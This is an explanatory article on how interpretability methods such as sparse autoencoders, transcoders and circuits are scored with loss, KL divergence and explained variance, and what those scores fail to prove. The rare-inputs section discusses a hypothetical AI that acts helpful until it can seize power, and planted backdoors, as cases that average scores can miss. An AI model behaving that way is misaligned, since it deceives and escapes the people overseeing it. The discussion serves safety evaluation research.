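# Loss and KL divergence as measures of interpretability methods, and what they leave unproven

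## What is being scored: explanations that stand in for parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and intervenes on a trained neural network's internals to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Many of its methods produce a simplified stand-in for some part of the network. The stand-in may be a description of a layer's activity as a combination of a few components, a more readable replacement for the layer itself, or a small subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces a whole behaviour. To test a stand-in, researchers usually put it in place, run the network, and measure how much worse the predictions become or how far they move from the original network's. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this check among the usual ones for sparse autoencoders, the best-known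 kind of stand-in.

Loss and KL divergence are computed from a model's predictions, so an explanation can reproduce those predictions and still be wrong about which internal parts caused them. It is hard to determine when this happens.

### From text to a distribution over next tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into its output, a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The intermediate numbers computed inside the network are its activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

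In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for the current token can take in something about an earlier one. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) then transform the vector at each position separately, through a nonlinear function. Neither sort overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream after layer ℓ is just a sum:

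$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLP layers have added. This is convenient for anyone who wants to experiment on the network, because one term of the sum can be altered while the others stay as they were. It also means that everything downstream then works from an altered total.

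### Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the model might give "Mary" a probability of 0.7, "John" 0.2 and "them" 0.1.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many predictions. Here the correct token is "Mary", to which the model gave a probability of 0.7, so this prediction contributes −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If a stand-in lowers that probability to 0.5, the contribution rises to about 0.69.

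KL divergence compares the original model's whole output distribution with the altered model's. For each token, one takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the altered one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities. Suppose a stand-in leaves "Mary" at 0.7 but swaps the other two, so that "John" gets 0.1 and "them" 0.2. "Mary" contributes nothing, "John" contributes 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139, and "them" contributes 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.07, although the loss on this prediction is unchanged. KL divergence also requires no correct answer, since the original model's output serves as the reference.

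### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations in better units. Its encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat h$. These directions are the SAE's features, and the hope is that each corresponds to something a person can name. In its standard form, training minimises

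$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on feature activity, and λ sets how much error the training will accept in return for fewer active features. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active at once. An L0 of 50 means that about 50 features, out of a dictionary of many thousands, make up the vector for a typical token.

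To test an SAE, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activations there with the reconstruction $\hat h$, and run the later layers on it. The layers before and after are unchanged.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder approximates the computation in an MLP layer. It has the same sparse middle as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured a transcoder's fidelity by replacing one MLP layer with it and calculating how much the model's cross-entropy loss changed on a large body of text.

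A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the substitution to every layer of the model. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, as in a per-layer transcoder, but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used CLTs to build a "replacement model", in which the CLT's reconstructions replace all MLP outputs while the attention layers compute as before. This is a harsher test than replacing a single layer, because later reconstructions start from activations that earlier ones have distorted, and the errors can compound. With the largest CLT, the replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting ones,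 so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

A circuit is a subset of the model's existing components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. According to Miller and colleagues, the most studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model has to supply the name that has appeared only once. To test a circuit, researchers run the prompt, replace every activation outside the circuit with some substitute value, and compare the result with the full model's. They use KL divergence or a measure tied to the task, such as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The circuit literature calls the outcome a faithfulness score.

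Researchers can also do the reverse, running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring only the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that in this version the restored signal can spread through connections outside the circuit. The first version prevents this by replacing the values on all the outside connections during a normal run.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

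Ablation removes the information an internal signal carries by replacing the signal with something else. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a comparison of ablation methods, computes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resampling ablation uses the value that the same component produces on a different prompt, often a corrupted version of the first. For the John and Mary sentence, the corrupted version might have Gary, Nora and Naomi in the three name slots, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer.

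A hypothetical component that outputs a single number shows how much these choices can differ. Suppose it outputs 7 on the John and Mary prompt and 3 on the corrupted twin, and its outputs on the reference prompts are split evenly between 7 and 3, so their mean is 5. A later unit computes 4 minus the component's output, or 0 if the result would be negative, so it normally outputs 0 or 1.

| What replaces the 7 | Value the later unit receives | What the later unit puts out |
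|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 7 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Value from the corrupted twin | 3 | 1 |

Zero ablation was supposed to silence the component, but it produced a signal four times as strong as any real prompt produces. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns of this effect and recommends the mean as arguably a better way to represent missing information, since it is the best general guess at an unknown value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not inherently neutral for a component. But the mean can be a value that no actual prompt yields, such as the 5 in the example. Resampling always inserts a value that the component really produces, but for a different sentence.

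Ablation methods also differ in what they preserve. Mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the set of prompts and keep what is constant, as Miller and colleagues explain. If all the prompts share one sentence template, the components outside the circuit still supply the generic grammar, and the circuit only has to produce the right name. Zero ablation removes those components' contribution to the grammar too.

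Circuits should therefore need more parts to pass a zero-ablation test, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that they do. According to the paper, zeroing even an irrelevant component can give relevant components later in the network inputs outside their normal range. In image-recognition networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. So the severity of an ablation has to be checked for each network, and a faithfulness score means little to a reader who doesn't know which ablation produced it.

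### Same output, different steps

Two separate properties matter in all these tests. Output fidelity is how closely a model's outputs or loss are preserved when an explanation stands in for part of the model. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the explanation describes the steps the model itself uses, not just steps that give the same outputs. The terms are easy to confuse because a "faithfulness score" in the circuit literature measures output fidelity.

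Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the gap with sorting algorithms, which reach the same result in many different ways. Mergesort and quicksort are two textbook examples, which *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also pairs. Both turn the list 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves into (1, 3) and (2, 4), then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number, say the 3, puts the smaller numbers (1, 2) on one side and the larger (4) on the other, sorts each side and joins the pieces.

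Computer scientists call two procedures extensionally (or functionally) equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered, whatever their inner steps. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many other algorithms match any given one on any finite set of inputs. Tests of output fidelity usually establish less than this equivalence, because they use a sample of inputs and accept an approximate match.

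Changing an intermediate value distinguishes mergesort from quicksort. After its first stage, mergesort holds (1, 3) and (2, 4), while quicksort holds (1, 2), 3 and (4). If we change the 2 to a 5 at that point and let each algorithm finish, mergesort returns 1, 3, 5, 4 and quicksort returns 1, 5, 3, 4. Someone who had explained a mergesort program as quicksort would therefore predict the wrong output here, despite predicting every normal output correctly.

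Ameisen and colleagues similarly define the mechanistic faithfulness of their replacement models as the extent to which the replacement and the original respond alike to perturbations. They had a particular reason to want this definition, because the replacement they build to study a single prompt matches the original's outputs on that prompt exactly by construction. To build it, they add a correction for the CLT's error at each layer and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They state that the exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

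The worry differs for each kind of explanation. A transcoder is newly trained, so it may have learned to compute the output from the input in a way the original layer never does. A circuit consists of the model's own parts, but those parts may produce the behavior only when ablation has changed their inputs, and not in the intact model. This matters for anyone who hopes to use such explanations as a safety check. Barez and colleagues argue that if researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and find none, the original may still contain one.

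## What the scores establish in theory

A raw change in loss is hard to judge, since an increase of 0.3 might be large for one model and small for another. Researchers therefore usually convert it to a percentage, with the loss of a deliberately damaged model set as 0%. The percentage depends on the kind of damage as well as on the explanation.

### Loss recovered and its baselines

Loss recovered is the share of the loss gap between the damaged baseline and the original model that the explanation closes:

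$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{alt}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{alt}}$ is its loss with the stand-in in place, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is its loss after the damage. For SAEs, the damage is usually zero ablation of the activations that the SAE reconstructs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, define the score this way, as does *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to models of proteins. An SAE that always outputs zeros then scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activations perfectly scores 100%.

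Suppose the original loss is 3.0, splicing in an SAE raises it to 3.3, and zero ablation raises it to 11.0. The SAE has recovered 7.7 of a possible 8.0, or 96%. If mean ablation raises the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE has recovered 1.7 of a possible 2.0, or 85%. Zero ablation is slightly worse than giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, which would produce a loss of about 10.8, so almost any reconstruction would score well against it.

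*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation because, according to the paper, replacing activations with zeros pushes later layers outside their normal range and can destabilise the mechanism many models use to track word order.

The gap also depends on where in the network the stand-in goes. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything that later layers receive about the prompt, whereas zeroing one attention layer removes only one term from the sum that makes up the stream. If removing that layer raises the loss by only 0.05, a stand-in that raises it by 0.01 recovers just 80%, even though it adds far less loss than the SAE that scored 96%. Percentages from different sites in a network therefore can't be compared directly.

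*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that substituting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 gave a zero-ablation score of 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what a model would normally reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The missing 1.8% of the gap therefore corresponds to whatever GPT-4 gained from the other 90% of its compute. Converting loss into compute is more informative than loss recovered, but it requires knowing the losses of smaller models, which take a lot of compute to obtain. A large shortfall in compute also matters less if the explanation is only for one narrow task. If GPT-3.5 did half as well as GPT-4 on some task and an explanation preserved 80% of GPT-4's performance there, the explanation would have captured something that the weaker model lacked.

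A second baseline comes from causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping in activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* sets the zero point by shuffling the correct labels, so each prediction is scored against the answer to some other input. This corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. The resulting loss is higher than that of an uninformed but calibrated guess, because confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. The appendix warns that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

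In an experiment on a model that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced, the final hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, which left the loss at 1.22. But 26% of the sequences were balanced, so giving every input a 26% chance of being balanced would have produced a loss of only 0.573. If the original model's loss was close to zero, the shuffled baseline works out at about 4.4, and this constant guess would have recovered about 87% of the loss. The 72% therefore can't be read as "most of the way to understanding the model". Doing worse than a constant guess doesn't make the hypothesis worthless, though. The scrubbed model is as confident as the original, so its mistakes add far more to the loss than a cautious guesser's, and its outputs may still carry a good deal of information about the right answer.

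KL divergence has a percentage form too. In SAEBench's version, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes out, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{altered})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{zero-ablated})}$$

and it inherits the same dependence on the baseline.

### Explained variance

Explained variance is the share of variation in a layer's activations that a reconstruction reproduces. To calculate it, researchers divide the squared error of the reconstruction by the squared error they would get from using the average activation every time, and subtract the result from 1:

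$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

ProtSAE reports the fraction itself as normalised mean squared error. "Explained variance" refers to several variants of this formula, and switching between them can change the results considerably.

Explained variance doesn't depend on the model's outputs. For example, activations might vary along two directions, with variance 99 along the first and 1 along the second, while later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction has an explained variance of 99% but loses everything that affects the output. A reconstruction that keeps only the second has an explained variance of 1% and leaves the output unchanged.

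In real SAEs, squared error and downstream loss are usually related. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the change in loss when sparsity was fixed and only the SAE's size varied. The relationship was looser across training methods. The paper's own type of SAE improved on earlier ones more in downstream loss than in squared error.

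### How the change in loss relates to KL divergence

Take a single prompt, and write $d$ for the true distribution of the next token, $p$ for the original model's distribution and $q$ for the altered model's. The expected loss of $q$ is

$$L(q) = -\sum_x d(x) \ln q(x) = H(d) + \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(d)$ is the entropy of $d$, the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. No model can reduce it. The same holds for $p$, so when one loss is subtracted from the other the entropy cancels:

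$$L(q) - L(p) = \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, p) = \sum_x d(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence from the original model to the altered one averages the same logarithms with different weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The change in loss and the KL divergence are guaranteed to agree only if the label distribution $d$ equals the original model's distribution $p$. Otherwise the change in loss can be zero or negative while the outputs differ. For example, if two possible next tokens are each correct half the time and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a replacement that gives them 0.3 and 0.7 has the same expected loss, but the KL divergence is above zero.

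| Altered model's probabilities | Change in loss | KL from original to altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.087 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.424 | 0.154 |

In the first row, the model's preference has reversed with no increase in loss. In the second, its predictions have become more accurate, so loss recovered would exceed 100%. The first stand-in is the worst by KL divergence, but the third is the worst by loss.

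On text like its training data, a well-trained language model's probabilities are close to the real frequencies, so the gap between the two measures should be small on average. The gap matters more on narrow tasks, and for components that sometimes help the model and sometimes hurt it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes one such component, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier tokens. To test their explanation, the researchers removed everything the head did except what the explanation covered, and compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head. The explanation recovered 82% of the head's net effect on loss. It recovered only 45% when they counted the absolute change at each token, so that improvements on some tokens could not offset harm on others. The researchers attribute the lower figure to a long tail of cases where the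 head isn't very useful to the model. On the 1% of tokens with the most extreme changes in loss, the explanation captured 73.3%.

This kind of cancellation also affects causal scrubbing. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* asks why researchers compare losses there instead of output distributions, and suggests the alternative of keeping the loss but using the original model's outputs as the labels. For cross-entropy, this sets $d$ equal to $p$, so the change in loss is exactly the KL divergence.

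The *Causal scrubbing* appendix argues for using the expected loss because some of what a model does may be noise, and a measure that compares full behaviour would require explaining the noise too. For example, a randomly initialised network has definite outputs but does nothing interesting. This is a fair reason when explaining why a model performs well, but KL divergence is the better measure of output fidelity when explaining what the model does, since that includes its mistakes.

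### What a low KL divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence does put a limit on how far the output probabilities can have moved. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that for any set $A$ of possible next tokens

$$|p(A) - q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

with KL divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. A divergence of 0.1 nats allows a difference of at most √0.05, or about 0.22. If the original model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.7, the altered model must give it at least 0.48. No comparable bound follows from a small change in loss, as the first row of the table shows.

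A reported KL divergence is normally an average over many inputs, so the bound applies to the average difference in probability. The difference on a single input can be much larger. If the average divergence is 0.1 nats, up to a tenth of the inputs could have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at 1 nat the bound is 0.71.

The bound also applies to only one token at a time. Over a longer text, the divergences of successive predictions add up, averaged over the texts that the original model would write. At 0.1 nats per token, the total reaches 2 nats after 20 tokens, and Pinsker's bound is then 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The texts may still be similar in practice, but a low per-token score doesn't establish that.

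KL divergence in this direction also gives little weight to tokens that the original model almost never produces. If an altered model puts 5% of its probability on such a token and scales down the rest proportionally, the divergence is only about 0.05 nats, even though the altered model would produce that token about one time in twenty.

### Rare inputs

The average can also hide a complete change of behaviour on a few inputs. Suppose the original and the altered model differ by 10 nats on one input in a million and agree everywhere else. They would differ by that much if the original were certain of a token and the altered model gave it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The difference adds 0.00001 nats to the average, which rounding would remove. A test set of 100,000 random inputs would also have less than a 10% chance of including such an input.

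AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters. Critics of loss recovered imagine a superintelligent AI that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it could seize power. On ordinary data, the explanation "it is a helpful assistant" would account for all of the AI's loss. Yet running the AI would be a disaster, even though running the explanation in its place would be safe. They conclude that a score can rule out such an AI only if it covers all possible inputs, because nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter.

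Defenders reply that people would find the danger by studying the explanation, which is meant to show how the model works, rather than by looking at its score. If an explanation accounted for nearly all of a treacherous model's loss in terms a human could follow, it would have to include the part of the model that checks whether seizing power is possible. In the usual stories about deceptive AI, the system reasons about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs, including those where it then decides to behave well. So someone who had explained 99.9% of the loss on the training distribution, and had confirmed that the explanation matched the model's internals, would probably understand almost everything of interest that the model learned in training.

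The defenders concede that the crucial part might be in the last 0.1%. They also concede that it might have got into the model by some route other than ordinary training, for instance if an attacker planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Finally, they concede that a high score is easy to get on algorithmic tasks, because people already know a procedure that works and can write it down without looking at the model.

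The two sides are closer than they seem, and the critics accept that the percentage is a reasonable way to track progress. The reply is persuasive about explanations that a person can follow and that match the model's internals, but the score doesn't test for either condition. GPT-4's dictionary of 16 million features is hard to follow as a whole, and it scored well below 99.9%.

### Many mechanisms for the same outputs

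If the KL divergence is zero on every possible input, the original model and its stand-in are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output distribution for every input. Any score computed from outputs alone must then be the same for both, so no such score can show, however it is calculated, whether they share a mechanism.

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives two extreme examples. A lookup table that lists the model's output for every input matches the model exactly but explains nothing. And if the goal is to explain the loss of a model that never makes a mistake, a function that always returns zero matches that loss too.

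A network can have many plausible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. They ask whether the standard tests of mechanistic interpretability can likewise identify a single explanation, and they train networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

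Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every subset of its neurons and connections that could form a circuit by deleting everything else and running what remained on its own. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in all.

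They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places that might implement it. They tested each match by intervening: they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two still gave the same answer. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching algorithm to network that passed perfectly, including matches for both algorithms. So tests that intervene inside the network can also fail to identify the mechanism, at least when the researcher is free to choose which neurons and which ranges of activation stand for each variable.

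As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Explanations of large models may therefore be less ambiguous, since these models have to use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

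A circuit counted as perfect if its rounded outputs were correct, which is a cruder test than KL divergence, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has very little effect. But in similar XOR networks, many of the perfect circuits are not contained in one another, so such connections don't explain all of the variety. Comparing unrounded outputs doesn't reliably single out one circuit either. In one such network, trained without noise, one circuit matched the full model more closely when the inputs were slightly perturbed, while another did so on inputs far outside the training range.

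Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think others need to show why the problem would disappear at scale. Their results are still consistent with a network having definite workings, because it performs one fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that anyone can list. The difficulty is choosing between shorter descriptions of that sequence.

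If two explanations have the same score, whether the choice between them matters depends on the purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model might likewise not mind which explanation they use. The choice does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model contains a dangerous mechanism, because the two explanations may give different answers.

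### Beyond accuracy

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's own activations at each layer. This is close to mechanistic faithfulness. They call output fidelity "behavioural faithfulness". Others use "faithfulness" more loosely. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, use loss recovered to assess what they call model faithfulness, even though the score is computed only from losses.

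*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, draws on the philosophy of science to examine how to choose between competing explanations. It opens with a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation in this field must at least refer to real entities inside the model, trace a causal chain step by step from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false.

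They define accuracy, one of several virtues in their framework, as the probability of the observed data given the explanation. If the data are next tokens, cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over tokens, so the usual scores measure accuracy and little else. Simplicity is a separate virtue, which can be defined as the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These definitions can rank the same explanations differently. Another virtue is fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.

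They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. An explanation $E$ has this property if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy and $k$ is a measure of complexity. A patch that rescues an explanation from contrary evidence raises the first term, but it has to raise it by more than it adds to the second. The lookup table fails badly here, since it needs a new entry for every input.

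Such criteria would eliminate many bad explanations, but they wouldn't necessarily leave only one. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected for using one more component. Causal content and falsifiability look more useful for identifying the mechanism, because they require predictions about what will happen inside the model after an intervention. SAEBench makes a similar point about a narrower measure, the trade-off between sparsity and output fidelity, which it calls "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

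### Matching the model and being right about the world

All of this concerns whether an explanation is true of the model. A high score also doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the world the model was trained on. If a model predicts house prices from a spurious pattern in its training data, a faithful explanation has to include that pattern.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely but lose the model's predictive advantage over simpler models. Suppose a network accounts for 90% of the variation in house prices, the rest being noise, and a linear model fitted directly to the prices accounts for 87%. A simpler surrogate that reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's outputs would account for only about 85.5% of the variation in prices, less than the linear model, because its errors add to the network's. Similarly, on several real regression datasets, surrogates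 with high fidelity to a neural network predicted the outcomes less well than linear models that had not been fitted to the network.

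## How the scores are used to rank methods

Almost any stand-in can score better if it is made more complicated. An SAE reconstructs activations better with 200 features per token than with 20, and a circuit that contains every connection in the model has a perfect score by definition. Researchers therefore compare two methods by using each to build several stand-ins of different complexity and plotting score against complexity. The method with the better curve ranks higher. For dictionaries, the horizontal axis is usually L0, and the vertical axis is the loss, the loss recovered, the KL divergence or the reconstruction error. For circuits, the horizontal axis is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps.

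### Reading a fidelity–sparsity plot

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. The model handles the image and the text prompt in two streams, each with its own MLP layers. Each transcoder received the current step as an extra input. To find out whether this helped, Mazur and colleagues retrained some transcoders without it, using three sparsity penalties, so each curve has three points. Their vertical axis is the normalised error, which is 1 minus the explained variance, so points to the lower left are better. At the middle penalty they obtained these values:

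| MLP layer | With the step | Without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, text | error 0.0013 at L0 23 | error 0.0013 at L0 109 |
| Layer 12, image | error 0.287 at L0 192 | error 0.287 at L0 202 |
| Layer 6, image | error 0.283 at L0 138 | error 0.306 at L0 126 |

In the text row, the two transcoders have equal error, but one needs almost five times as many features, so the comparison is clear. In the layer 12 image row, they are practically tied. In the layer 6 image row, one has less error and the other has fewer active features, so two points aren't enough to rank them. The full curves for the image stream coincide, so the two transcoders are at different points on the same trade-off.

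Curves can also cross, so that the ranking depends on the sparsity level at which the methods are compared. Xu and colleagues compared their Scale SAE, which divides its dictionary into "experts" and uses only some of them on each token, with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. On biomedical questions, the TopK SAE recovered slightly more loss at an L0 of 4 or less, and the Scale SAE recovered more at 8 or above.

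### From reconstruction curves to compute

The practice began with the first SAEs for language models in 2023. Nobody had a list of a language model's true features, so researchers trained and judged SAEs on sparsity and fidelity instead. According to *SAEBench*, most new designs then aimed for a better trade-off between the two.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) changed the vertical scale from loss to pretraining compute, which gave the 10% figure for GPT-4. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, so researchers can convert one to the other. They plot the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute, find the altered model's loss on that curve, and read off the compute.

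Because loss only falls as training compute increases, converting loss to compute can't change the order of two SAEs for the same model, but it does change how large the difference between them looks. Suppose zero ablation adds 8 nats of loss and, near the end of training, each halving of compute adds 0.1 nats. An SAE that recovers 99% of the loss then corresponds to about 57% of the compute, and one that recovers 98% corresponds to about 33%.

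Also in 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues claimed that transcoders do at least as well as SAEs. They trained both on three models, varied the sparsity penalty, and measured the loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of web text. They used the unmodified model's loss as the best case and the loss after mean ablation of the MLP layer as the worst. Transcoders had an equal or better tradeoff between loss and sparsity on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. The researchers also judged 50 random features of each kind, without knowing which was which, and found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

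They acknowledged that they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed transcoders. Mazur and colleagues later compared the two in their image generator, using identical architectures and training setups at three layers in both streams, and again found transcoders comparable or modestly better. This gives the original claim some support, though the model was of a very different kind and the measure was reconstruction error. Even equal results arguably favor transcoders, because they have a harder task.

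### What has to be equal

Methods should be compared at similar sparsity. SAEBench recommends training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, because many other measures of quality also vary with sparsity. If the score is a percentage, the methods must also be compared at the same layer and against the same damaged baseline.

The text used for scoring matters because a dictionary may work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the Switch SAE, an earlier design that uses one expert at a time, did not beat the TopK SAE on web text and fell further behind on biomedical questions.

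Methods matched on one resource can still differ widely on another. Xu and colleagues compared SAEs that used the same number of arithmetic operations per token, which meant limiting the TopK SAE to 768 features while their own had 24,576. The activations of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so the TopK dictionary may have been no larger than the vector it was supposed to break into parts. The result shows which design does more with a given amount of computation, but not which would do better with dictionaries of equal size.

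A method's ranking also depends on how much of the original model is kept. Replacing one MLP layer is far easier than replacing all of them, and keeping the original attention patterns makes the task easier still. With error corrections like those Ameisen and colleagues use, even a useless dictionary reproduces the original output exactly. Researchers who report output agreement therefore need to state which parts of the model were original.

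### SAEBench

SAEBench uses loss recovered as one of eight measures. The others include automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description where it will activate, and sparse probing, which checks whether one feature or a few can identify a known concept. Another measures feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them but miss the rest because other features activate on those words instead. A test of selective editing checks whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

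The suite compares seven designs in over 200 SAEs, trained on the middle layers of two language models. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct the activations with small parts of its dictionary as well as with all of it. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the other designs on the older measures of sparsity and fidelity, so a researcher who looked only at those measures would have rejected them. But they came first on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, and their lead in separating concepts grew with dictionary size.

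Most of the eight measures assess whether features are clean and useful, so together they don't test mechanistic faithfulness. Ranking first among SAEs may also be a modest achievement, since simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common set of tasks, models and scores, with public leaderboards and a private test set. The tasks are the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual twin for resampling ablation. The benchmark's faithfulness score is

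$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the logit for the right answer and the logit for the twin's answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated.

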